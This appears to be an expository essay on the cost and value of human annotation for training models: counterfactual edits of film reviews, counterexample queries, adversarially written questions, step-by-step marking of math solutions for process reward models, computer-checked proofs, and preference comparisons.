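A classifier that learns a bad rule from its training data repeats the same mistake wherever the rule applies. If most of the horror films in the data got poor reviews, the classifier may treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried to prevent this by paying people to edit film reviews. Each worker changed a review just enough to reverse its verdict while keeping it coherent. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports movie to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Researchers call the original and edited reviews together counterfactually augmented data.

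### How an edit rules out a shortcut

Suppose a classifier scores reviews on two features. Opinion is +1 for "gripping" and −1 for "dull", and genre is +1 for romance and −1 for horror:

score = a × opinion + b × genre

Suppose a classifier scores a film review as a × opinion + b × genre, where opinion is +1 for gripping and −1 for dull, genre is +1 for romance and −1 for horror, and a positive score means a positive review. If the training data contains only gripping romances and dull horror films, the labels require only that a + b be above zero. A classifier that uses only opinion (a = 1, b = 0) and one that uses only genre (a = 0, b = 1) both fit the data perfectly. Labelling another thousand gripping romances would not help to choose between them.

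An annotator edits "a dull horror film" to "a gripping horror film" and marks it positive. This label requires a − b to be above zero, which rules out the genre classifier. If the two classifiers were equally likely beforehand, the edit provides one bit of information, while another gripping romance would provide none. If every review is edited this way, each genre appears equally often with each label, and least-squares training gives genre a weight of exactly zero.

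The annotator doesn't need to know that the model was relying on genre. The rest of the review stays the same and now appears with both labels, so the model can't use any of it as a shortcut. An edit also gives more definite information than the contrast documents that Zaidan and colleagues made by deleting highlighted phrases, since those only had to be less clear-cut than the original.

### What five minutes of editing bought

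The workers, recruited on Mechanical Turk, took about five minutes to edit each review and earned $0.65 per edit. Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the edits, which left 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing. They also collected edits for a second task with pairs of sentences, and the whole study cost $10,778.

The table gives accuracy on the original test reviews and on their edited versions, for a support vector machine (SVM) that counts words and for BERT, an early pretrained language model.

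| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

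The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. It had given weight to words such as "horror" and "romantic", and these lost their influence when the edits were added to the training data. BERT relied on such words much less.

Comparing equal numbers of reviews favours the edits, because a label takes far less than five minutes. At 30 seconds each, which is slow by the standards of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, labelling another 17,300 reviews would take 144 hours, about as long as the 142 hours spent writing 1,707 edits. The row for 19,000 original reviews is therefore a nearly equal-time comparison with the mixed set of 3,400. BERT scored almost five points higher on original reviews when trained with the extra labels, and almost seven points higher on edited reviews when trained with the edits. Even this comparison favours the edits, because two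 workers edited each review and the researchers used only one version.

The edited test reviews also came from the same workers as the edited training reviews, so a model could score well on them by learning the workers' habits. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, and the SVM trained only on edits was poor at classifying originals. Text from other sources is a fairer test. BERT trained on the mixed set beat BERT trained on 3,400 originals by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. Kaushik and colleagues didn't report results on these for a model trained on the 19,000 originals, so it is unclear whether spending the same hours labelling originals would have closed the gap.

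Two people rarely edit a review the same way. The positions they changed overlapped by 26% on average, falling from 42% for the shortest reviews to 16% for the longest. Low agreement was mostly noise for highlights, but two different edits can both be correct, and varied edits show the learner more of what makes a review positive.

### A teacher who answers with counterexamples

The theory of learning from counterexamples is much older. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analysed a learner that can propose a complete rule and ask whether it is right. The teacher either accepts the rule or gives an example that the rule gets wrong. Angluin called the learner's question an equivalence query, and called a request for the label of one example a membership query.

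For some kinds of rule, the difference is enormous. Suppose a buyer judges kettles on 20 yes/no features, each of which may be required, forbidden or irrelevant. The learner can proceed as follows:

1. It starts with a rule that both requires and forbids every feature. These 40 conditions contradict each other, so the rule accepts no kettles.
2. The teacher gives a counterexample, which is a kettle the buyer would accept. The learner deletes the 20 conditions that this kettle breaks.
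3. The learner proposes the shorter rule. Every further counterexample removes at least one more condition.

A learner that receives counterexamples never needs more than 41 proposals, while one that receives only labels might need more than a million labels. If all 20 features matter, only one of the 1,048,576 possible kettles is acceptable, and the learner may be told "no" for every other one first. Angluin proved that telling the learner its rule is wrong, without giving a counterexample, doesn't help in the worst case.

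Counterexamples can also be nearly useless. If the learner could only propose rules that accept exactly one kettle, the teacher could answer each wrong proposal with the kettle it wrongly accepts. Each answer would eliminate only one possibility, so the learner might again need a million queries.

For other rules, the learner needs both kinds of query. Suppose the buyer has several alternative lists of required features and accepts any kettle that satisfies one of them. The teacher gives an acceptable kettle that the current rule misses. To find which features matter, the learner removes them one at a time and asks the teacher for a label after each change. With five lists and 20 features, this takes at most six proposals and 100 labels. Angluin and Slonim showed in *Learning Monotone DNF with an Incomplete Membership Oracle* that such rules remain learnable in a reasonable number of queries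 even when half the requests for labels go unanswered, whereas proposals alone can take exponentially many.

Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries reliably, since it is hard to spot a case that a complicated rule gets wrong. Angluin suggested labeling random examples instead, until one contradicts the rule. To be 95% sure of catching a rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time, the first check needs 74 labels, or 369 if the tolerance is 1%.

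The people who edited film reviews never saw the classifier, so many of their edits were not counterexamples to it. BERT trained on 1,700 original reviews already classified 82% of the edits correctly. At five minutes per edit, producing one that BERT got wrong took 28 minutes, while labelling ordinary reviews at 30 seconds each would reveal a mistake every four minutes. Edits are therefore worth the extra time only if they expose mistakes that ordinary reviews seldom reveal.

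### Naming the difference instead of writing it

A person can often say what distinguishes two examples much faster than they can rewrite one of them. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studied a learner that gives a similar example as the reason for each prediction. The learner might label a seahorse "mammal" because it resembles a horse. The annotator then corrects the label to "fish" and gives a feature that distinguishes the two animals, "lives in water".

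This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It couldn't separate all fish from all mammals, because whales also live in water. The learner adds "does not live in water" to its rule for horse-like animals and never confuses those two groups in that way again.

Suppose the animals fall into m such groups. Each group's rule needs at most m conditions, and every mistake adds one condition to one rule, so the learner makes at most m² mistakes. With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether the animals have 20 features or a million. Dasgupta and colleagues also ran the method on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 features, using a program that picked a distinguishing feature at random. In one run, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly.

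The proof assumes a teacher whose features are always consistent with the same hidden groups. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) extends it to teachers who sometimes break this rule. None of this work timed people, but naming a feature should take seconds when the features have names. The feature that makes a review sarcastic is harder to name, and editing the review may be an easier way to convey it.

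### Editing a question or writing a new one

Film reviews already exist, so the alternative to editing one is labelling another. For many tasks, people also have to write the examples, so the alternative to editing is slower. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, tested editing on such a task, using yes/no questions about a paragraph of text. Workers changed up to four words of an existing question to flip its answer, and other workers checked the results. This produced 17,000 questions from about 4,000 originals.

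The researchers compared training sets with the same total cost. If an edit costs r times as much as a new question, a group of one original and three edits costs as much as 1 + 3r new questions. They paid $0.20 per edited question and guessed that a new one would cost about $0.60, so r is about one third and each group costs about as much as two new questions. The budget for 1,500 new questions would therefore buy about 750 groups, which contain 3,000 questions.

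At that ratio, RoBERTa trained on the groups scored about 10 points higher on a test set of questions edited by experts and 5 points higher on questions from another dataset. The advantage remained up to a ratio of about 0.6. When edits cost as much as new questions, the two training sets gave similar results. The second test set had only 260 questions, so the 5-point gain amounts to 13 questions.

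Whether an edit takes longer than an unedited example depends on the task. Editing a film review takes five minutes and labelling one takes 30 seconds or less, so an edit takes at least ten times as long as a label. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) cites evidence that writing a new example for this task takes about as long as editing an old one, so it is fair to compare equal numbers of new and edited examples.

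One study trained RoBERTa on 8,300 examples from Kaushik and colleagues' second task, of which 1,700 were originals and the rest edits, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. On sentences from other kinds of text, the model trained with edits did no better. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals did help, but adding the same number of new ordinary examples helped as much. On test sentences containing an irrelevant negation, the model trained with edits did worse than one trained on the originals alone.

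Huang and colleagues suggest that edited examples contain less variety. The edited set had about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set, because each edit repeats most of its original.

### Why edits cover too few features

A more serious drawback of a minimal edit is that it teaches the learner to ignore whatever stayed the same, even if it matters. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a lady standing near her two children, who are eating a pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this. An annotator can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears in both a true sentence and a false one, so a simple learner learns to ignore numbers and will miss the error in "three children".

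This removed genre in the two-feature example. The same arithmetic removes any genuine clue that the annotators never change. Joshi and He proved for a simple linear model that edits covering too few genuine clues can be worse than no edits.

To see whether this happens in practice, they sorted the inference edits into six types, such as replacing single words, inserting words or changing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on every type. The model trained on insertions was 79% accurate on other insertions and 55% accurate on edits to negations, compared with 75% and 69% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. Training on more types of edit improved accuracy on text from other sources, even with the total kept at 1,400 examples.

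Workers tend to make the same few easy kinds of edit. The inference data contained 2,760 replaced phrases but only 200 changed negations. As a result, adding more edits soon stopped helping much. Edited examples beat ordinary ones on text from other sources only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. A separate comparison of two models suggests that stronger models gain less from edits. BERT scored 60.2% after training on edits and 59.7% after training on ordinary examples, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% and 73.8%.

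Edits can strengthen the shortcut they were meant to remove. Many people turn a true sentence into a contradiction by adding "not", so negation words became a better predictor of contradiction in the edited data than in the original. On sentences where negation suggests the wrong answer, models trained on edits scored 56%, compared with 63% for models trained on ordinary examples.

### Questions written to fool a model

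The film editors had no feedback on whether their examples were counterexamples, but a model can provide it. In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that make a model fail, while the model answers them live. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They assigned 741 workers to write questions that the model BERT would answer wrongly, questions that another model, ELECTRA, would answer wrongly, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each.

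In pilot studies, writing five questions took two to three minutes. Writers earned $0.75 for every five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model. About 13,600 of the 50,000 questions written to fool BERT ended up in the set of questions that did. At roughly 30 seconds per question, each counterexample took about two minutes of writing, including the questions that failed, far less than the 28 minutes for film edits.

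Training on these counterexamples helped on tests of the same kind. On three earlier adversarial test sets, RoBERTa trained on them got 6 to 10 percentage points more questions exactly right than RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary questions. But on 12 datasets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For BERT, it was significantly better on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six. On biomedical questions, BERT got 35% exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 24% after training on ones that had fooled it. One exception was DROP, a dataset whose questions were also collected adversarially, where models trained on adversarial questions often did better.

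The comparison used equal numbers of ordinary questions and questions that fool the model, although a question that fools the model requires nearly four times as much writing. Comparing them for equal time would have favoured ordinary questions even more.

The workers had learned what the model was bad at and concentrated on it. About a third as many questions began with "when" in the set that fooled BERT as in the ordinary set, probably because BERT was good at dates. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT gets little practice with easy but common ones. Training on a random selection from everything the adversarial group wrote, including failed attempts, usually gave better results than training on the successful questions alone.

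### Edits written by models

Joshi and He suggested having models generate varied edits and people label them, which is now common. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts a language model to change a sentence as little as possible so that a given label applies, the same task Kaushik and colleagues gave to crowd workers.

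Checking an edit should be much quicker than writing one. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each edit and $0.15 to verify it, so if pay was proportional to time, a check took about 70 seconds. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system for finding shortcuts in classifiers, which uses edits meant to remove a suspected shortcut without changing the label. A person checked 100 edits that a second model had already approved, and found that 94 still had the correct label and 98 had removed the intended feature. At those rates, a person would spend about 75 seconds on checking for each usable edit, instead of five minutes on writing one.

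Longer documents are harder to turn into counterexamples. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used models to introduce errors into the logic of scientific papers. Annotators checked 92 of the altered versions and judged 88% of the changes to the logic correct, but their agreement with each other was only moderate to substantial.

People may not need to check every edit. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) describes pairs of captioned images that differ in one detail. Removing the pairs that people had labelled incorrectly made little difference to the models trained on the data. Other systems use models to do the checking. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, Claude Opus gets one attempt to correct a failure, and the system discards anything that fails again. A person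 then audits a sample, and 100 checks take about two hours however many edits the models produce. But as with labels written by models, a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. A model had checked and approved the six wrong labels in *UNMASK*, which all involved subtle shifts in meaning.

Training on these edits has had the same mixed results as training on human ones. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) concerns opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. Adding edits from a simple prompt raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 68.7%, and edits from a system that also validates them raised it to 74.6%. Accuracy on ordinary examples rose only from 87.2% to 88.4%. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested models on counterexamples written by people. Training on model-written edits generally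 helped with sorting texts by topic, but made English inference worse.

Models can also make larger changes than people usually do. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings this produced better training data than people's minimal edits. Looser rewriting adds variety that the human edits lacked, but makes it less certain what changed the label.

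### When a counterexample is worth the minutes

Suppose again that the classifier has confused genre with opinion. An existing positive review of a horror film would correct it as well as an edited review. If an edit takes five minutes and a label takes 30 seconds, an annotator can label ten reviews in the time it takes to write one edit. If more than one review in ten breaks the pattern, labelling will usually be the faster way to get one, and the other labels are useful too. If only one in a hundred does, finding it takes 50 minutes on average, so editing is ten times faster. If a model writes the edits and a person spends 75 seconds on each usable one, editing is faster whenever fewer than about four reviews in ten break the pattern.

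This assumes that nobody knows what the shortcut is. Someone who already suspects that the learner relies on the word "horror" can search for reviews that contain it and label those, or set the learner to ignore the word. Editing is most useful for shortcuts that nobody has noticed, provided the editors vary what they change. Project organizers could ask workers for a fixed number of edits of each type, since workers otherwise make few edits of some types.

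Edits are also more useful for testing than for training, because a test needs far fewer of them. Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in collecting edits as training data but still recommended them for testing. They cite figures of one to three minutes per edit by experts for most datasets. Even at five minutes each, editing 50 film reviews would take about four hours. Those 50 reviews are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 51% that did not show up at all on the ordinary test reviews.

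## Marking each step of a mathematical solution

A counterexample shows that a model's answer is wrong. If the model took ten steps to reach that answer, the learner also has to identify which step to change, which is the credit assignment problem again. Annotators eased this problem in the film reviews by highlighting phrases, and in mathematics they can mark each step as right or wrong.

### A ten-step solution that fails at step four

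Suppose the first three steps of a ten-step solution are right, the fourth contains an error and the final answer is wrong. If the only label is that the answer is wrong, it doesn't show which step caused the mistake. Training typically makes all ten steps less likely, including the three good ones. Good steps also appear in solutions that succeed, so training eventually corrects this, but it can take many solutions.

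An annotator who marks step four as the first error labels steps one to three as right and step four as wrong. The learner gets no information about steps five to ten, which may be valid deductions from a false result.

An annotator who checks a ten-step solution and stops at the first error has only eleven possible answers, one for each step where the first error could be and one for no error, so the marks carry fewer than ten bits. Suppose half of all solutions are right, and the first error in the others is equally likely to be at any step. A verdict on the whole solution then gives one bit, and marking the first error gives 1 + ½ × log₂ 10, or about 2.7 bits.

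If both tasks cost the same per minute, marking each step would be the better choice if it took less than 2.7 times as long as judging the whole solution. But when a problem has a known answer, a program can compare the solution's final answer with it, so the verdict takes no human time. The annotator's work then adds only the other 1.7 bits.

### How annotators labelled PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, the best-known collection of step marks, with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). PRM800K contains 800,000 marks on a language model's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators gave each step +1 if it was right, −1 if it was wrong, and 0 if it was not wrong but made no progress.

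In the first phase, annotators often marked several possible next steps at each point and could write their own step if all were wrong. In the second phase, which supplied most of the data, they marked complete solutions and stopped at the first error. New annotators took a thirty-question screening test, and were tested as they worked with control questions whose correct marks were known.

In one example, the problem was to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The annotator gave 0 to the first two steps, which only described the plan. The third step got −1 because it factorised 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ × 5⁵. The later steps contain no new mistakes, but they lead to 320,000 instead of 40,000.

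Lightman and colleagues stopped marking steps at the first error partly to simplify the comparison with outcome supervision. Both methods then provide the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one, step marking adds only the location of the first error. Stopping there also keeps the annotation work similar, since an annotator without an answer key has to look for the first error anyway to decide whether a solution is right.

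Stopping at the first error also avoids having to decide how to mark a sound deduction from a false result. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong. However, stopping early loses information when a model later corrects its own mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore proposes marking both the steps that build on an error and the point where the model abandons it, and uses language models as annotators.

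### Step marks against final answers

Lightman and colleagues used their marks to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is right. The score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so one low probability is enough to make the score low. Ten steps at 95% each give 0.60, and lowering one of them to 10% reduces the score to 0.06.

For each of 500 test problems, a language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions and the reward model trained on step labels chose one. Its choice was right on 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained on final answers was right on 72.4%, and taking the most common answer was right on 69.6%. Newer models do far better on such problems, so only the differences between these scores are still of interest.

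Even the differences are hard to interpret, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The model trained on answers learned from many more solutions, chosen at random, while the model trained on annotators' step labels learned mostly from solutions selected because they were hard to judge.

A second experiment removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller reward models, using the large step-trained model in place of human annotators. The small models all learned from the same solutions, but each received one of three kinds of feedback: marks on each step up to the first error, the large model's label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step marks gave the best results at every training set size. The large model's whole-solution labels also beat the answer check, probably because the check rewards bad reasoning that happens to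 reach the right answer.

Choosing which solutions to mark also helped. A preliminary reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem, and most of those selected for marking had high scores but wrong final answers. Such a solution must contain an error that the reward model missed, so it is a counterexample that nobody had to write. Lightman and colleagues estimated that this selection made each marked solution 2.6 times as useful as a random one. The large model did the marking, and it works at the same speed on every solution. Human annotators would probably need longer to find the error in a convincing solution, so their gain per minute is likely to be smaller.

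### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A year earlier, training on final answers alone had seemed almost enough. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. Some models learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Others saw five worked examples and then learned from whichever of their own solutions reached the right answer. The table gives the share of wrong final answers and, among solutions with right answers, the share with a mistake in the reasoning.

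| What the model learned from | Reward model that chose the solution | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Answer-trained | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from an answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained | 13.8% | 5.5% |

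Without a reward model, training on human-written solutions and training on final answers led to almost the same number of wrong answers, although a human-written solution contains hundreds of words or word fragments and a final answer contains at most four. But the model trained on final answers made more mistakes in the steps before the answer. One of its solutions stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gave the right number of face masks.

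Reward models trained on final answers were also quite accurate on individual steps. Their predictions agreed with human step marks 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels they were trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning is less likely to spoil the result.

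The reward model trained on step labels had a small advantage over the one trained on final answers in the study by Uesato and colleagues, and a larger one in the 2023 study. The later study used harder problems and far more step labels than the 9,856, on 1,560 solutions, that Uesato and colleagues had. Their step-trained model also started from the answer-trained one, which left less room for a difference between the two.

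Annotators agreed well on where a failed solution first went wrong, with a kappa of 0.915. When the final answer was right, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was also right, but kappa was only 0.34. This is partly because most of these solutions are sound, and kappa is lower when one label dominates. But Uesato and colleagues also found that mistakes are more subtle when the final answer is right. Step marks are therefore least reliable when flawed reasoning leads to a right answer, which checking the answer can't detect.

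The team first asked annotators to mark the wrong step and correct it. They dropped the second part because correcting was hard to explain precisely and they had no easy way to measure agreement between corrections.

### How long a mark takes

Neither study shows how much a model learns from a minute of step marking. Uesato and colleagues published no times. PRM800K records the time spent on each solution, but Lightman and colleagues compared formats by the number of solutions rather than by time. In the greatest common factor example, the annotator marked the first three steps and four alternatives to the third in 278 seconds, or about 40 seconds per mark, but we can't estimate the average from one example.

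Two other projects give a rough idea of how much marking times vary. For *ROSCOE* (2022), experts took about two and a half minutes per example to check each step of a short piece of reasoning for several types of error. Olympiad-level proofs take far longer. Pandit and colleagues report more than 500 hours of work on 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, including three rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. As 58% of the steps were right, each mark carries at most 0.98 bits, so the annotators provided at most 0.06 bits a minute, compared with up to 21 for people judging single words.

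People who can do this work are also expensive to hire. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed Uesato and colleagues' qualifying test, which used grade-school problems. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of whether models can find the first error in a solution, needed annotators who knew mathematics at a doctoral level. Three annotators marked each solution, and more joined if they disagreed. If five could not settle it, the researchers discarded the solution.

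### Can final answers replace step marks in theory?

With enough solutions, a learner might work out the value of each step from final results alone, much as a diner could work out the price of each dish from the totals on many bills. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this can work. Their learner looks for step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals. With high probability, its error in predicting how well a new model will do is at most a constant times

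H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions, |R| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the allowed chance of failure. If nothing else changes, doubling the number of steps multiplies the solutions needed by eight. That is expensive, but it is polynomial growth, so final results are not hopelessly worse than step marks.

C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the old model did when it produced the data. If the new model is twice as likely to make the best choice at each of ten points, it could be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to produce one particular solution from start to finish. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals would depend on this whole-solution ratio. Jia and colleagues showed that the single-step ratio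 is enough, and it can stay near two when many routes pass through the same situations, as in a maze.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches the opposite conclusion for long chains of reasoning. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, leaving at most a fraction η of the signal. The final result therefore carries usable information about a step only if the number of steps after it is below roughly

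ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

where n is again the number of solutions and Δ² is the strength of the original signal. Emadi's example is a factory process with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 tested items, which gives a horizon of 47 steps. Doubling the number of items adds only about four more. With the same η, 38% of the signal from step four would survive to the end of a ten-step solution, so final answers could be enough for the short problems that Uesato and colleagues used.

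Jia and colleagues assume that a solution's value is the sum of its steps' values, and their bound is useful only if C stays small. Emadi instead assumes that a solution succeeds only if every step is right, and that C grows exponentially with length. If a solution has a hundred steps, each with a 99% chance of being right and worth one point when it is, it scores 99 points on average, but all hundred steps are right only 37% of the time.

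C could plausibly grow exponentially for written reasoning. If a "situation" includes all the text so far, only one route leads to it, so the ratio for the last step equals the ratio for the whole solution. C stays small only if the learner can treat differently worded solutions as having reached the same point.

Emadi's analysis also suggests checking the work at intervals as a compromise. If every step degrades the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are best. The number of checks still has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the solution, so long proofs still take a lot of time to supervise.

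### Step labels from repeated sampling

A program can estimate where a solution went wrong without a human marker. *LeanPRM* (2026) names Math-Shepherd, from 2023, as an early system of this kind. A common version works as follows:

1. A language model writes a solution.
2. After each step, the model finishes the solution 16 times from that point.
3. The program counts how many of the 16 reach the known answer.
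4. It labels the step as right if at least one does.

In the ten-step example, perhaps 12 of the 16 continuations succeed after step three and none after step four, which locates the error at step four. People supply only the answer key, so the method needs no more human labelling than answer-only training, as *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) points out.

The labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is right. If a model recovers from a certain mistake 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 continuations will succeed and the program will label the mistake as correct. On a problem so hard that the model succeeds only 5% of the time even after a correct step, the program will label that step as wrong 44% of the time.

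Comparing success rates before and after a step is a fairer way to judge it. A fall from 75% to 10% suggests a mistake, but a rate that stays at 5% suggests only that the problem is hard. Jia and colleagues proved that this kind of difference can serve as an ideal step reward when the learner can sample continuations, while the success rate alone can mislead.

Most automatic labels also add little. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 565,096 solutions to problems with pictures. Labelling the 3.2 million steps took about 51 million continuations, but only 3.6% of the steps were labelled as wrong. They selected a tenth of the data, choosing solutions that mixed right and wrong steps and whose "right" steps had often led to success. Training on this tenth worked as well as training on all of it.

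### Models that explain their marks

Khalifa and colleagues trained a reward model, ThinkPRM, that writes out its reasoning before marking a solution. A language model wrote many step-by-step checks of solutions, and the researchers kept those whose marks agreed with the human ones in PRM800K. This took about 1% of the PRM800K labels, or 8,000 marks. If 40 seconds per mark were typical, that would be about 90 hours of human work instead of 9,000. The saving is possible because the language model can already check mathematics, so the human marks are needed only to select its good checks.

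In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a model to mark the steps of a solution without giving it any step marks to learn from. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks every step and then judges whether the whole solution is right. Training rewards only the final judgement. Checks that find real errors tend to lead to correct judgements, so training reinforces careful checking even though nobody grades the step marks.

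The researchers used 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. On ProcessBench, where the score combines accuracy on faulty and on faultless solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 79.4. ThinkPRM scored 59.1, but it was built on a different model, so the comparison shows little about the training methods. A better comparison used the same starting model for both methods, one related to the 4-billion-parameter model above. It scored 63.8 without further training, 61.7 with labels from repeated sampling and 77.7 with the new method.

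Fan and colleagues also proved a lower bound on what the model's reasoning reveals about the steps:

step information ≥ H(outcome at first sight) − H(error rate) − H(outcome | steps)

Suppose a solution initially seems equally likely to be right or wrong (1 bit of uncertainty), the model misjudges 5% of solutions (0.29 bits), and knowing which steps are right leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.61 bits of information about the steps. This bound can never exceed one bit, because a verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit. Locating the first error in a failed ten-step solution takes another 3.3 bits, so the evidence that the method finds errors comes from the benchmark, not the proof.

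The formula also implies that the method should struggle when the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, because training then gives it no incentive to check them. The method should also struggle when success depends only loosely on individual steps, because judging the outcome then reveals little about them. On tasks in which a model uses tools and talks to users, the gains in finding the first error were only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

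All these shortcuts need a reliable verdict that takes little effort to get. An open-ended proof has no short answer to compare with a key, and most of the problems Pandit and colleagues chose were open-ended. One reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on their test, and the weaker models they tried marked nearly every step as correct.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Pandit and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as the grand example of a problem whose solution needs rigorous checking at every step. Thirteen months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer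 checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

In "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), mathematician Michael Rubinstein used separate computer checks to confirm both the proof and a shorter, 76,000-line version. Even the shorter version would take a person 21 hours to read at one line per second. Because a computer checks the steps, nobody has to mark them or even be able to follow them.

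*LeanPRM* uses Lean's checks to label the steps of proofs, then trains a reward model for proofs written in ordinary language. This provides step labels for open-ended problems without expert annotators.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, that statement is only a few lines long: every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. They also have to check the definitions behind the statement and check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses.

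A mistake could go unnoticed in the definitions. Textbooks often introduce the zeta function as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which converges only when the real part of s is above 1. Mathematicians extend the function to other inputs by a different method. Lean's mathematical library assigns 0 to any infinite sum that does not converge, so defining zeta by the sum alone would make it zero at every input with a real part of 1 or less. The formal statement would look right, but a short, valid proof would show that it was false.

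Every step would be correct, so checking the steps can't reveal this error. A person can find it by testing the definition against known values, if they pick one that the mistake affects. At 2, the faulty function gives the correct value, π²/6, but at 0 it gives 0, where the zeta function equals −½.

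## Marking passages against choosing the better answer

Developers rely heavily on preference comparisons because answer keys and proof checkers can't judge most of what people ask chatbots to write. An annotator who has read two long answers to choose the better one could also mark what was wrong with each, and several studies have measured whether this is worth the extra time.

### How a choice trains a language model

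A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training fits the scores to the annotators' choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the exponential rule for selecting words from a list, applied to a list of two. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 73%. Training reduces the loss, which is −ln P for the annotator's choice, averaged over all comparisons. In this example the loss is 0.31 if the annotator prefers A and 1.31 if the annotator prefers B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more.

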